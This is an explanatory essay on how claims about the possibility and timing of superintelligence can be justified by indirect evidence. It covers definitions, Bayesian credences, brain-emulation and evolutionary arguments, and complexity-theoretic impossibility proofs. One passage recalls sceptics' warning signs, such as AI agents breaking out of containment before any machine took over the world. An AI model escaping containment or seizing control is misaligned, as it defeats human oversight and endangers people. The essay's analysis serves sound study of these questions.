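# How claims that superintelligence is possible or probable can be justified without direct evidence

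## What is claimed, and what would count as evidence for it

A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field. Nobody has observed one, but since the 1960s people have argued that such a machine could exist, that it probably will, and sometimes that it will exist by a stated year. Others have denied some or all of this. The dispute belongs partly to computer science and partly to epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, because both sides make claims about something they cannot examine. How far anyone should believe these claims depends on exactly what they are, and writers have meant different things by "superintelligence".

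### Definitions of superintelligence

The statistician I. J. Good gave the first well-known definition of superintelligence in a 1965 article. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good reasoned that such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". This prediction about what the machine would do is not part of the definition, which only sets a threshold. The threshold is severe if taken literally, because a machine that wrote worse poetry than a single gifted poet would not meet it.

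In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", rather than in all fields. The fields include scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. A superintelligence could be a digital computer, a network of computers or a piece of cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he does not regard them as intellects, and they do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

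Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, which most people now call human-level AI. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Most of the increase in intelligence from AI to AI++ comes after AI+. A machine slightly better than Einstein at physics, and slightly better than the best person at everything else, would be AI+ but far from superintelligent.

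The mouse comparison makes sense only if there is a scale for measuring distances between minds. Chalmers admits this and assumes such a scale for the main argument, then offers a way to do without it by comparing systems on one particular capacity at a time, such as programming ability or some kind of reasoning. Chalmers also judges intelligence by behaviour alone, so a machine that produced superintelligent outputs would count as superintelligent whether or not it understood anything.

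*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written by a group mostly at Google DeepMind, sets the highest bar of the four. It compares the machine with organisations instead of individuals. An artificial superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it must do so on virtually all tasks, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts have only the technology of 2010, because human performance rises as tools improve, and experts with unlimited tools could build a superintelligence and hand it the problem. The definition excludes systems that are superhuman in only one domain, such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program.

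The same machine could be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition but not by DeepMind's. For example, a system might be much smarter than any living scientist in every science, yet unable to match what a whole research field achieves in a decade. Observing it at work would show that it meets Bostrom's definition, but not whether it meets DeepMind's. Two forecasters who predict superintelligence in very different years may therefore agree about how machines will progress and differ only in how they define superintelligence.

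### Four claims that people run together

Someone who says that superintelligence is coming may mean any of these:

1. Superintelligence is possible: the laws of nature permit it, and people could acquire the means to build it.
2. It will probably exist some day.
3. It will probably exist by a given date.
4. It will arise through an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid growth in machine intelligence that machines cause by improving machines.

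Good made nearly all of these claims in one sentence, quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. He wrote that it was "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and that it would be the last invention they need make, since it would lead to an intelligence explosion. The century ended without such a machine. This counts heavily against Good's date, but not against the possibility of building one, because no law of nature depends on the year 2000.

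People need to put a number on "probably" before they can argue about it. Philosophers call a degree of belief between 0 and 1 a credence, and on this scale "superintelligence will probably exist" means a credence above 0.5. It is incoherent to be more confident that superintelligence will exist by 2050 than that it will ever exist, or more confident that it will exist than that it is possible. Confidence in the explosion claim also can't coherently exceed confidence that superintelligence will exist, since the claim includes its arrival.

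Within those limits, the claims differ, and so does the evidence for them. Some claims concern dates. In a 1998 paper, Bostrom argued for superintelligence within the first third of the twenty-first century, and much of his case was a calculation about hardware. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed about 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Bostrom put the human brain between 10¹⁴ operations per second, which the roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated from the retina, and 10¹⁷, which comes from counting neurons, synapses and signals. Reaching the lower figure takes about six doublings, or six years if speed doubles every twelve months and nine if it doubles every eighteen. Bostrom therefore estimated that the hardware would arrive between 2004 and 2008. For the higher figure, the same calculation gives 2015 or 2024.

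If chips had improved at half the expected pace, all of those dates would have been later, and so would Bostrom's timetable. The slower pace would have been evidence about when a machine could outthink people, but not about whether one can.

The explosion separates from the rest just as cleanly. The philosopher David Thorstad is its best-known recent critic, and Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, is willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence. Thorstad's quarrel is with the growth that is supposed to follow, and the arithmetic shows how much hangs on the rate:

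| Assumed growth in machine intelligence | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|
| 2 per cent a year | almost 350 years |
| Doubling every two years | about 20 years |
| Bostrom's 2014 model, with an ever-rising growth rate | 17.9 months |

Only the bottom row describes an explosion as most of its advocates mean the term. But a machine a thousand times more intelligent than a person, if that phrase has a clear meaning, would be a superintelligence whether it took 18 months or 350 years to reach that level. Evidence that research grows harder as the easy discoveries run out, which is one of Thorstad's main points, counts strongly against the bottom row but much less against the top one.

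Superintelligence could also be reached without an intelligence explosion. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes: larger versions of present systems, a new paradigm in AI, large collectives of AI agents, and recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research. An explosion would come from the last route, so a proof that recursive improvement always stalls would not rule out the other three.

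Such a proof would lower a person's credence in superintelligence by an amount that depends on how likely she thinks the other routes are. Suppose her credence that superintelligence will some day exist is 0.6, made up of 0.2 for arrival through an explosion, the most famous route, and 0.4 for arrival by some other route. If she then learns for certain that it will not come through an explosion, and learns nothing else, she removes the 0.2 from both her credence and the total, which leaves 0.4 out of 0.8, or 0.5. If she had thought an explosion was the only route, her credence would have fallen to zero.

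Conversely, evidence that machines are improving machines is not yet evidence of superintelligence, because the improvement may be narrow. Chalmers points out that an explosion in one capacity raises another only to the extent that the two are correlated. Gains in programming ability might lead to further gains and improve mathematical reasoning too, while wisdom, one of Chalmers's doubtful cases, lagged behind. Definitions of "intelligence explosion" also differ. *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers's later response to commentators, defines it as a rapid increase *to* superintelligence, so reaching superintelligence is part of the meaning. Under the looser definition in the list above, growth can be explosive for a while and then stop before reaching superintelligence.

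### Direct and indirect evidence

Direct evidence of superintelligence would be an observation of one or of its effects. A machine that met DeepMind's test in many fields would count. There is no such evidence, so claims that superintelligence is possible or probable have to rest on indirect evidence.

Indirect evidence for a claim is an observation of something other than the thing claimed that is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. Such evidence is not inherently inferior. Doctors use it when they diagnose an infection from a blood test without seeing the infection itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) states that data support a hypothesis if and only if they are more probable given the hypothesis than given its negation.

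People tend to check whether an observation fits a claim, but not whether it would be just as likely if the claim were false. AI companies would be expected to make confident announcements if superintelligence were near, but also if they simply needed to raise a lot of money. To the extent that the announcements are equally likely either way, they are not evidence that superintelligence is near.

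Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, turns the comparison into arithmetic. It needs two inputs. The prior is the credence a person holds before counting the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The rule is simplest in odds, where the odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so that a credence of 0.2 is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1:4. Then:

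**new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives a medical example. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, so the prior odds of sickness are 1:4. A test comes back positive for 90 per cent of the sick and 30 per cent of the healthy, which gives a likelihood ratio of 90/30, or 3. A positive result therefore changes the odds from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43 per cent. The result more than doubles the probability that the patient is sick, but the patient is still more likely to be healthy.

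If the disease were rare, with prior odds of 1:99, the same positive test would give odds of 3:99, or a probability of about 3 per cent. If two doctors agree about the test but disagree about the patient, the odds form makes clear that their disagreement is about the prior. A second positive test multiplies the odds by 3 again, from 3:4 to 9:4 in Yudkowsky's example, but only if the two tests' errors are independent. If both tests react to the same harmless protein in the blood, the second adds little or no evidence.

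Both inputs are much less certain for superintelligence. A laboratory can find the 90 and the 30 by counting patients, but nobody has a sample of civilisations, some that built a superintelligence and some that never did, in which to count how often a given sign appeared. The numbers have to come from argument. The rule is still useful because anyone applying it must state how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false, and because people who disagree can see which of the two inputs they disagree about.

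### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI is now ahead of leading humans on some research problems. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works for the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with the company's model Claude. Alpöge said Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (Golden, 2026, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*). Two organisations that work on computer-checked proof endorsed the result the next day, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026).

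Public AI models do not yet surpass humans in practically every field. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports new tests of public models by the evaluation group METR. The models did worse on tasks that required judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they were asked to design new evaluations of AI and produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, tried Anthropic's newest public model before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he calls it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but still well behind in important areas. That standard already leaves out physical work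 and dealings with other people. The journalist Timothy B. Lee writes in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (2026) that AI seems to be transforming mathematics and programming but is not close to doing the same for the work of lawyers, architects or salespeople.

None of the definitions, from Good's to DeepMind's, fits a system with that profile. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about current models, which they describe as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough even for human-level AI. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is therefore at most indirect evidence. It supports the claim that superintelligence is coming only if such a proof was more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

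The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks AI's recent success in mathematics was plainly evidence for superintelligence. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago, sceptics in the field used to say plenty of warning signs would come before any machine took over the world. Their examples included AI agents that break out of containment and AI solutions to major mathematical problems, even Millennium Prize Problems such as the Riemann hypothesis. People who said this had more or less committed themselves in advance to counting these signs as evidence, with a likelihood ratio above 1, and Aaronson has little patience with those who now want a different sign. The astrophysicist Adam Frank is less impressed by the inference. In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, written in October after an earlier run of AI results in mathematics,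 Frank (2026) calls those results an achievement without reservation. But humans gave the machines both the problems and the record of earlier human work on them, and Frank doubts that success under those conditions means superintelligence is near.

In Bayesian terms, Frank's point bears on how probable the evidence would be if superintelligence were nowhere near, which people skip. If machines can solve famous problems by drawing on a century of human groundwork, such solutions might well have turned up anyway. In an invented example, a person starts with a credence of 0.2 in superintelligence by 2050, and thinks AI proofs of this kind had a probability of 0.9 if it is coming by then and 0.3 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 3, so her credence rises to 0.43, as with Yudkowsky's patient. If Frank persuades her to raise the 0.3 to 0.8, the ratio falls to 1.125 and her credence rises only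 to 0.22.

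## Whether a machine could match the human mind

A machine that far exceeded the best people at practically all kinds of thinking would also match a typical person at most of them. A sound argument that human-level AI is impossible would therefore rule out superintelligence too, and several writers believe they have such an argument. Their opponents start from the established facts that human brains exist and that blind natural selection produced them. The two sides often use the word "possible" in different senses.

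### Four kinds of possibility

Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, physically possible if the laws of nature allow it, and technically possible if people could build it with means they have or could acquire. Anything technically possible is also physically possible, and anything physically possible is also logically possible, but the reverse doesn't hold in either case. An engine that runs forever without fuel involves no contradiction, but the conservation of energy forbids it. A flying pig probably breaks no law of physics, but nobody can make one. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used that example and added that "possible in principle bakes no bread". *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) quotes the line against people who argue that engineers will build a mind because minds are a kind of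 computation.

Epistemic possibility depends instead on what a person knows. Something is epistemically possible for her if nothing she knows rules it out. For example, computer scientists do not know whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Both answers are epistemically possible for them, but one is logically impossible, since a false mathematical statement could not have been true.

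Being able to imagine a robot that talks and reasons like a person is hardly evidence that one is possible. People could imagine such a robot about equally well whether or not physics allowed one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Medieval alchemists could picture lead turning into gold in a furnace, and nothing they knew ruled it out, but it was impossible because heat does not turn one element into another. They pictured grey metal going in and yellow metal coming out, and left out the atomic nuclei, which a furnace's heat cannot change. Someone who imagines the robot likewise leaves out whatever would have to go on inside it.

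The alchemists' method could not turn lead into gold, but physicists have since done it in minute amounts in particle accelerators. Likewise, a proof that one method cannot produce human-level AI does not show that every method would fail.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) treats the possibility of non-biological intelligence as more a philosophical disagreement than a technical one. It notes that even Bostrom, who thinks superintelligence is probably feasible, holds that nobody can guarantee this by reasoning alone. Showing that superintelligence is more than possible for all we know requires a premise about the world, and the existence of the human brain is the obvious candidate.

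### The emulation argument

Chalmers argues that people could reach human-level AI by copying the one system known to have human-level intelligence. An emulation, in this argument, is a simulation of the brain's internal processes that is close enough to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. The argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
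3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.

It follows that human-level AI will exist within centuries, unless something such as a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it.

Chalmers's argument relies on the premise that the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system of parts that obey laws and interact according to laws. The heart and the kidneys fit this description, and there is no biological evidence that the brain is an exception. Cartesian dualists reject the premise because they think a nonphysical mind acts on the brain and changes what the body does. Only this strong form of dualism threatens the argument. Someone who thinks that consciousness is nonphysical but never alters the firing of a neuron can still accept the claims about behaviour that the argument requires.

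Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for the strong form. Even if it were true, he says, people might be able to emulate or create the nonphysical processes, though this is not obvious. He does not consider the matter entirely settled, which seems right while so much about the brain is unknown. But this doubt is a reason to put the probability that a machine could match the human mind a little below 1, not near 0.5.

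The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued against the same premise in 1961 using a theorem of Kurt Gödel's about formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules that a computer could follow. For any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, there is a true sentence that cannot be proved within the system. Lucas argued that a human mathematician can see that this sentence is true, so she cannot be a machine running that system. He concluded that she cannot be a machine at all, because the same reasoning would apply to any other system.

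But she can see that the sentence is true only if she knows that the system is consistent. If the system described her own brain, with its billions of neurons and its record of mistakes, she would have no way to know that it was consistent. The physicist Roger Penrose, who developed the argument further, stated his conclusion more carefully. The essay *Paradigms for computation* quotes him as concluding that mathematicians do not use "a knowably sound calculation procedure" to find mathematical truth. They might still use a procedure that is sometimes wrong, or a sound one that nobody could know was sound.

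The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude does not settle this dispute. A computer with unlimited time can find any proof that a formal system allows by listing every possible proof, and Lucas and Penrose can both accept that. The proof does count against the cruder conclusion that computers cannot do mathematics and so cannot match human creativity, which many people draw from Gödel, according to *Paradigms for computation*.

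**People will be able to emulate the brain.** Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that no computer could reproduce human thought. Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Dreyfus held that people do not think by applying explicit rules to symbols, as the AI programs of the 1960s did. Chalmers answers that both objections are compatible with the brain being a mechanical system, and that the argument does not require the AI to be an ordinary computer. If the brain exploits unusual quantum processes, engineers could in principle build devices that exploit them too. Artificial neural networks, like the brain in Dreyfus's account, work without applying explicit rules to symbols.

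The AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord raised a related objection, that human minds belong to a class of systems more powerful than any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and that AI does not. Chalmers replies, in his response to critics, that if people are natural systems of that kind, then nature contains the necessary processes, and there is no obvious reason why an artefact could not use them. This reply defends the claim that an artefact could match the human mind, but it concedes, for the sake of argument, that a digital computer could not. If Penrose were right, a machine that matched the human mind would need something other than ordinary computer chips.

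Complexity is a harder problem for this premise than quantum physics. Chalmers supports the premise partly by noting that physical processes can, in principle, be simulated as closely as one likes, but the premise is about what people will be able to do. Simulating every particle in a brain could take more computing power than anyone will ever have. Emulation is practical only if a coarser simulation, perhaps of cells and their connections, still produces intelligent behaviour.

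In the reply, Chalmers gives a rough timetable for simulating the brain. He thinks that by the end of this century people will more than likely be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and how those connections change. He allows another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall structure, and a third for the body and its surroundings. These are seat-of-the-pants estimates, as he says himself. But an objector has to explain what would still prevent the simulation after 300 years, and the brain's complexity alone does not explain that.

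Three other critics, Susan Greenfield, Francis Heylighen and Chris Nunn, fear that AI will omit understanding, embodiment or culture. Chalmers proposes emulating those too, with a body and a social environment, which would take more computing. The engineer Igor Aleksander objected that designers would first need complete knowledge of themselves, but copying a mind does not require understanding it completely.

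**An emulation would be human-level AI.** The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block accept that a machine might behave exactly like a person but deny that this would make it intelligent. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese and answers Chinese questions by looking up symbols in a rulebook. Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a given length. Both produce the right outputs, apparently without understanding anything.

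Chalmers thinks that a system that duplicated the brain's internal organisation would also duplicate understanding, but his argument does not depend on this, because he measures intelligence by behaviour alone. This is a fair way to set the objection aside when the question is what machines could do, but it limits the conclusion. Someone who thinks that intelligence requires consciousness can accept all three premises in this behavioural sense and still say that no machine would be intelligent.

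The premises are not equally certain, and their probabilities multiply. Suppose a person gives 0.95 to the claim that the brain is a machine, 0.7 to the claim that people will be able to emulate it if it is one, and 0.95 to the claim that such an emulation would behave intelligently enough. Her credence that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.95, or about 0.63. If a neuroscientist persuades her to lower the 0.7 to 0.3, the product falls to about 0.27. The product is a minimum for her credence that people could build human-level AI, because they might do it without copying a brain. She adds to it whatever credence she gives to other routes.

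Showing physical possibility requires much less than this. If the brain is a physical system, then the laws of nature permit physical systems with human-level intelligence, because human brains exist. An exact physical copy of a brain, however it was assembled, would be another such system. This argument doesn't depend on estimating when neuroscience will be advanced enough to make one.

### What evolution shows

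The evolutionary argument, which does not rely on copying the brain, starts from the premise that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight or any understanding of what it was making. Engineers have both, so they should be able to produce such intelligence too, and much faster. To head off some objections, Chalmers restates the premise so that evolution did this "mechanically and nonmiraculously". An opponent must then claim that evolution had supernatural help, used processes no machine could replicate, or was extraordinarily lucky.

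The most serious objection to treating human evolution as evidence that engineers could build intelligence is that our evolution may have been luck. Suppose that intelligent life evolves on only one suitable planet in a trillion. Everyone who asks how hard it is to evolve will still live on a planet where it happened, just as they would if it evolved on one planet in ten. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises because the observer could not have observed some outcomes. Finding that intelligence evolved on Earth therefore seems equally likely whether its evolution is easy or extremely rare, which makes the likelihood ratio 1. If it is extremely rare, engineers who imitate evolution might run their programs for a trillion planets' worth of history without producing intelligence.

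Carl Shulman and Bostrom pressed this objection in a commentary on Chalmers's article and also looked for ways round it. One is the self-indication assumption, a rule under which people should treat their own existence as a reason to favour hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to how many more. If easy evolution would produce a thousand times as many observers as hard evolution, someone who began with even odds should move to 1,000 to 1 in favour of easy evolution. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to the rule. But the same reasoning would let people become almost certain, without any astronomical observations, that the universe contains a vast number of observers, and many philosophers take that as a reason to reject it.

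Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at similar traits, gives evidence that does not depend on that rule. Octopuses solve problems and learn quickly, yet their last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system. People had to find intelligence in their own ancestry, but they could have found none in octopuses. In an invented example, clever octopuses have a probability of 0.5 if complex brains evolve easily and 0.05 if they do not. Finding them then multiplies the odds that complex brains evolve easily by 10.

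Octopus intelligence is evidence only about the steps that octopuses took independently. It cannot show that the steps before the common ancestor of octopuses and humans were easy, because both lineages inherited them, or that the last steps to human intelligence were easy, because no octopus has taken them. Clever octopuses would be just as likely to evolve even if the rare event was whatever separates humans from other apes. Chalmers agrees with Shulman and Bostrom that the octopus is real evidence but does not settle the question.

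They also appeal to timing, in a line of reasoning that goes back to the physicist Brandon Carter. Animals with simple brains appeared very roughly 600 million years ago, and Earth may stay habitable for about another billion, which gives a window of 1.6 billion years. Call a step hard if it would normally take far longer than the window. On the rare planets where a hard step happens in time, it is about equally likely to happen at any point in the window. The chance that one hard step would be over within the first 600 million years is then 0.6/1.6, or 0.375. If several hard steps are needed, the chance that all of them would be over by then is 0.375 multiplied by itself once for each further step:

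| Hard steps between simple brains and humans | Chance of finishing as early as humans did |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.007 |

If every step were easy, the chance of humans arriving this early could be close to 1. Their early arrival is therefore good evidence against five hard steps but weak evidence against one. A single hard step would be enough to undermine the evolutionary argument, because the calculation puts no limit on how improbable that step might be.

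Even if intelligence evolves easily on a planet, engineers could find the process difficult to reproduce. Arkady Plotnitsky, another critic, suggested that evolution might need a degree of complexity that people could not reproduce in time. Chalmers replies that they need only a relevantly similar process, not the whole history of life, and that he would be surprised if that were out of reach. But because of the worries about complexity and selection, he gives the evolutionary argument a secondary role behind emulation. That ranking makes sense because emulation can start from an existing brain, which is compatible with the laws of physics however lucky its origin was.

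### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that a machine could not match the human mind by copying the brain. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs their argument as follows. The human brain is a complex system. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour. No such model of a complex system is possible, so human-level AI is impossible, and so is anything beyond it.

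Landgrebe and Smith argue that complex systems are hard to predict partly because their behaviour depends so much on their history. A system is Markovian if its next step depends only on the last one or two, and they say brains are not Markovian. They add that averaging a brain's behaviour over time loses information that matters. They conclude that the available statistical models, including those used in machine learning, do not fit such systems.

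Rapaport, an AI researcher at Smith's university, replies that this shows practical impossibility with current mathematics, not logical impossibility. Landgrebe and Smith write that complex systems do not meet the conditions for any "known type of mathematical model". To conclude impossibility from this, they need the further premise that no other type exists, which they do not prove. They also state that there are three types of logic a Turing machine can compute, but Rapaport lists three more, one of which researchers at the university had used in AI for some 40 years.

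He also doubts that prediction is necessary. Landgrebe and Smith ask that self-driving cars be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers are not that reliable, and a car that caused fewer serious accidents than people do would be good enough. Similarly, no model can predict the weather in a given town two months from now, yet a simulated atmosphere produces storms and fronts that behave much like real ones. An emulated brain would likewise only have to say the sort of thing that some competent person might say, not predict what a particular person will say next Tuesday.

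Rapaport goes a little far in holding that only a proof could give us reason to believe the missing premise. If generations of able mathematicians had tried and failed to model some system, that would be some evidence that they will keep failing. But it would be evidence about only one approach, and it would lower confidence in success without reducing it to zero. Landgrebe and Smith's argument is about means that people have, while technical possibility, as used here, also includes means that they could acquire.

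### A proof that learning a mind is intractable

Van Rooij and colleagues offer a mathematical proof, which Landgrebe and Smith do not. They grant that human thought is computation and that a program that behaves as people do exists, but argue that no one could find such a program by machine learning in a realistic time. Their "Ingenia Theorem" is that learning to behave like a human is intractable. This means that no method can solve the problem in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

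The theorem is about an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia. She can draw as many error-free examples as she has time for from a distribution of situations paired with human behaviours, and she can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. She must find a program, within a length limit, that picks a behaviour humans might show in a given situation. The standard is very low, because she needs to succeed only some of the time and the program only has to beat random choice by a margin that does not shrink too fast as situations become more complex. For example, if half of the possible behaviours are acceptable, situations take 100 bits to describe and the margin is 1 divided by the square of that number, a program that was right 50.01 per cent of the time would pass.

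The proof works by contradiction:

1. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved the hardness of a problem that van Rooij and colleagues call Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives samples of inputs and one-bit answers, with a promise that either some short, efficient program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than a coin. The solver has to say which.
2. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a tractable learning method. Give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance in place of human behaviour.
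3. Test the program it produces on fresh samples. If the program beats chance, a perfect program exists. If repeated attempts all fail, it almost certainly does not.
4. The learning method would then solve Perfect-vs-Chance tractably, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So there is no such method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that does not match the human mind, and that claims that AI will inevitably match it are false.

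Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces the error to the swap in step 2. Dr Ingenia's method only had to work on human behaviour, but the proof requires it to work on any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including ones that look nothing like human behaviour, such as the output of a cryptographic function designed to be unpredictable. A method could learn human behaviour and still fail on those other distributions. Van Rooij and colleagues proved only that no tractable method learns everything, which computer scientists had known in outline since the 1980s.

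Guerzhoy shows that the same proof leads to false conclusions when another task replaces human behaviour. It would establish that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, although neural networks have done so since 2012. It would even establish that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Real photographs have structure that arbitrary data lack, and a learning method with suitable built-in tendencies, or inductive biases, can exploit it. Human behaviour is structured too. For instance, people's recorded chess moves almost never break the rules.

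Defenders of the theorem could answer that people with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour contains the hard cases as well. Guerzhoy doubts that it contains them in a form that matters. If the data include the intermediate steps people write down, the algorithm becomes easier to learn. If the data leave those steps out, the task may become unnatural, like predicting messages encoded with a secret key, which no learner or human observer could do.

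The low standard is also a problem for van Rooij and colleagues' claim that existing systems fail to meet it, however impressive they look. A chatbot gives an acceptable answer to a paragraph-long question far more often than choosing characters at random would produce one. By the theorem's measure, that is much better than chance, on situations thousands of bits long.

*10 quick takes about AGI* argues more generally that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, because its results mostly concern deterministic, fully general solutions as problems grow without limit. Part of this criticism does not apply to the Ingenia Theorem, which covers methods that use randomness and need only approximate success. The criticism about full generality does apply, and it amounts to Guerzhoy's objection. Guerzhoy acknowledges that his objection does not prove that human behaviour is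 learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI inevitable.

### Whether the proof's assumptions still hold

Hirahara's intractability result, like most results of its kind, depends on an unproved assumption. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation*, Guerzhoy (2026) names two assumptions that such arguments rely on: that P does not equal NP, and that even algorithms that use randomness cannot solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. The steps above need the second, stronger assumption because their procedure uses random samples.

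In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a different assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which the number of steps needed to solve a basic logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the problem's size. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) describes the computer-checked proof in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, the same month. Neither refutation makes 3-SAT tractable, because the number of steps can grow more slowly than any exponential and still faster than every polynomial. P versus NP is still open. Both of the assumptions that Guerzhoy names therefore remain unrefuted, and so does the theorem.

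The refutations weaken the step from "intractable" to "astronomical". Van Rooij and colleagues write that scaling up to human-level situations would consume an astronomical amount of resources. Suppose a problem of size 400 takes 2⁴⁰⁰ steps, or about 10¹²⁰, which no computer could finish. If the number of steps instead grew as 2 to the power of the square root of the size, the same problem would take 2²⁰ steps, or about a million, which a phone could do in a moment. At size 10,000, even the slower formula gives about 10³⁰ steps, which is out of reach again. The number of steps for an intractable problem could grow at either rate. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a reason to expect the faster rate for many hard problems, but it is false.

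Guerzhoy's 2026 paper also applies the evolutionary argument to the claim that no physical process could tractably produce human-level language. Physical processes on Earth did produce it, so either the hardness assumption is false, or an exponentially unlikely event happened here and a selection effect explains why people are around to notice. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt the assumption. But it is easier to give up the claim of intractability, since evolution had to find only one kind of mind, not solve every problem of a general type. Van Rooij and colleagues can also reply that evolution never faced Dr Ingenia's task, because it did not learn from samples of human behaviour. Children come closer to facing it, and they succeed within a couple of decades with the help of inherited inductive biases.

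### Which kind of possibility each argument reaches

| Argument | What it supports, if sound | Where it is most open to doubt |
|---|---|---|
| People can imagine a thinking machine | Logical possibility at most | The imagined picture may hide a contradiction |
| The brain is a physical system | Physical possibility of a human-level artefact | Strong dualism |
| Emulation | Technical possibility, within centuries | Whether a coarse enough description of the brain will do |
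| Evolution | Physical possibility, and technical possibility if intelligence was not a fluke | A single very improbable step |
| Landgrebe and Smith | Technical impossibility with present mathematics | Whether a machine needs a predictive model of the brain |
| Van Rooij and colleagues | Technical impossibility of a learning method that works on every distribution | Whether human behaviour is as hard to learn as the worst case |

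Neither of the impossibility arguments bears on physical possibility, and van Rooij and colleagues explicitly accept that human-level AI is possible in principle. Anyone who thinks the brain works by physical law can therefore reasonably be highly confident that human-level AI is physically possible. Confidence that it is technically possible should be lower, because the best argument for that includes a forecast about neuroscience.

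## Whether there is room far above the human level

A perfect emulation of an average person's brain would be human-level AI, but making it more detailed would not make it cleverer than that person. The case for superintelligence needs two further claims. The first is that minds far better than the best human minds can exist, and the second is that people, or machines they build, can find a way to make one. The usual arguments for the first claim compare machines with brains, but they support different conclusions. A machine might outdo people because it thinks faster, because there are many copies of it, or because it has better ideas than any person would have, even with unlimited time.

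### Faster, more numerous or better

Genewein and colleagues list advantages that computers have over brains and that grow as hardware improves. A program can take in several books in seconds. Engineers can speed it up with more or faster chips, enlarge its working memory, and copy it along with everything it has learned. The copies can share new experience directly, whereas a human expert has to teach a successor for years.

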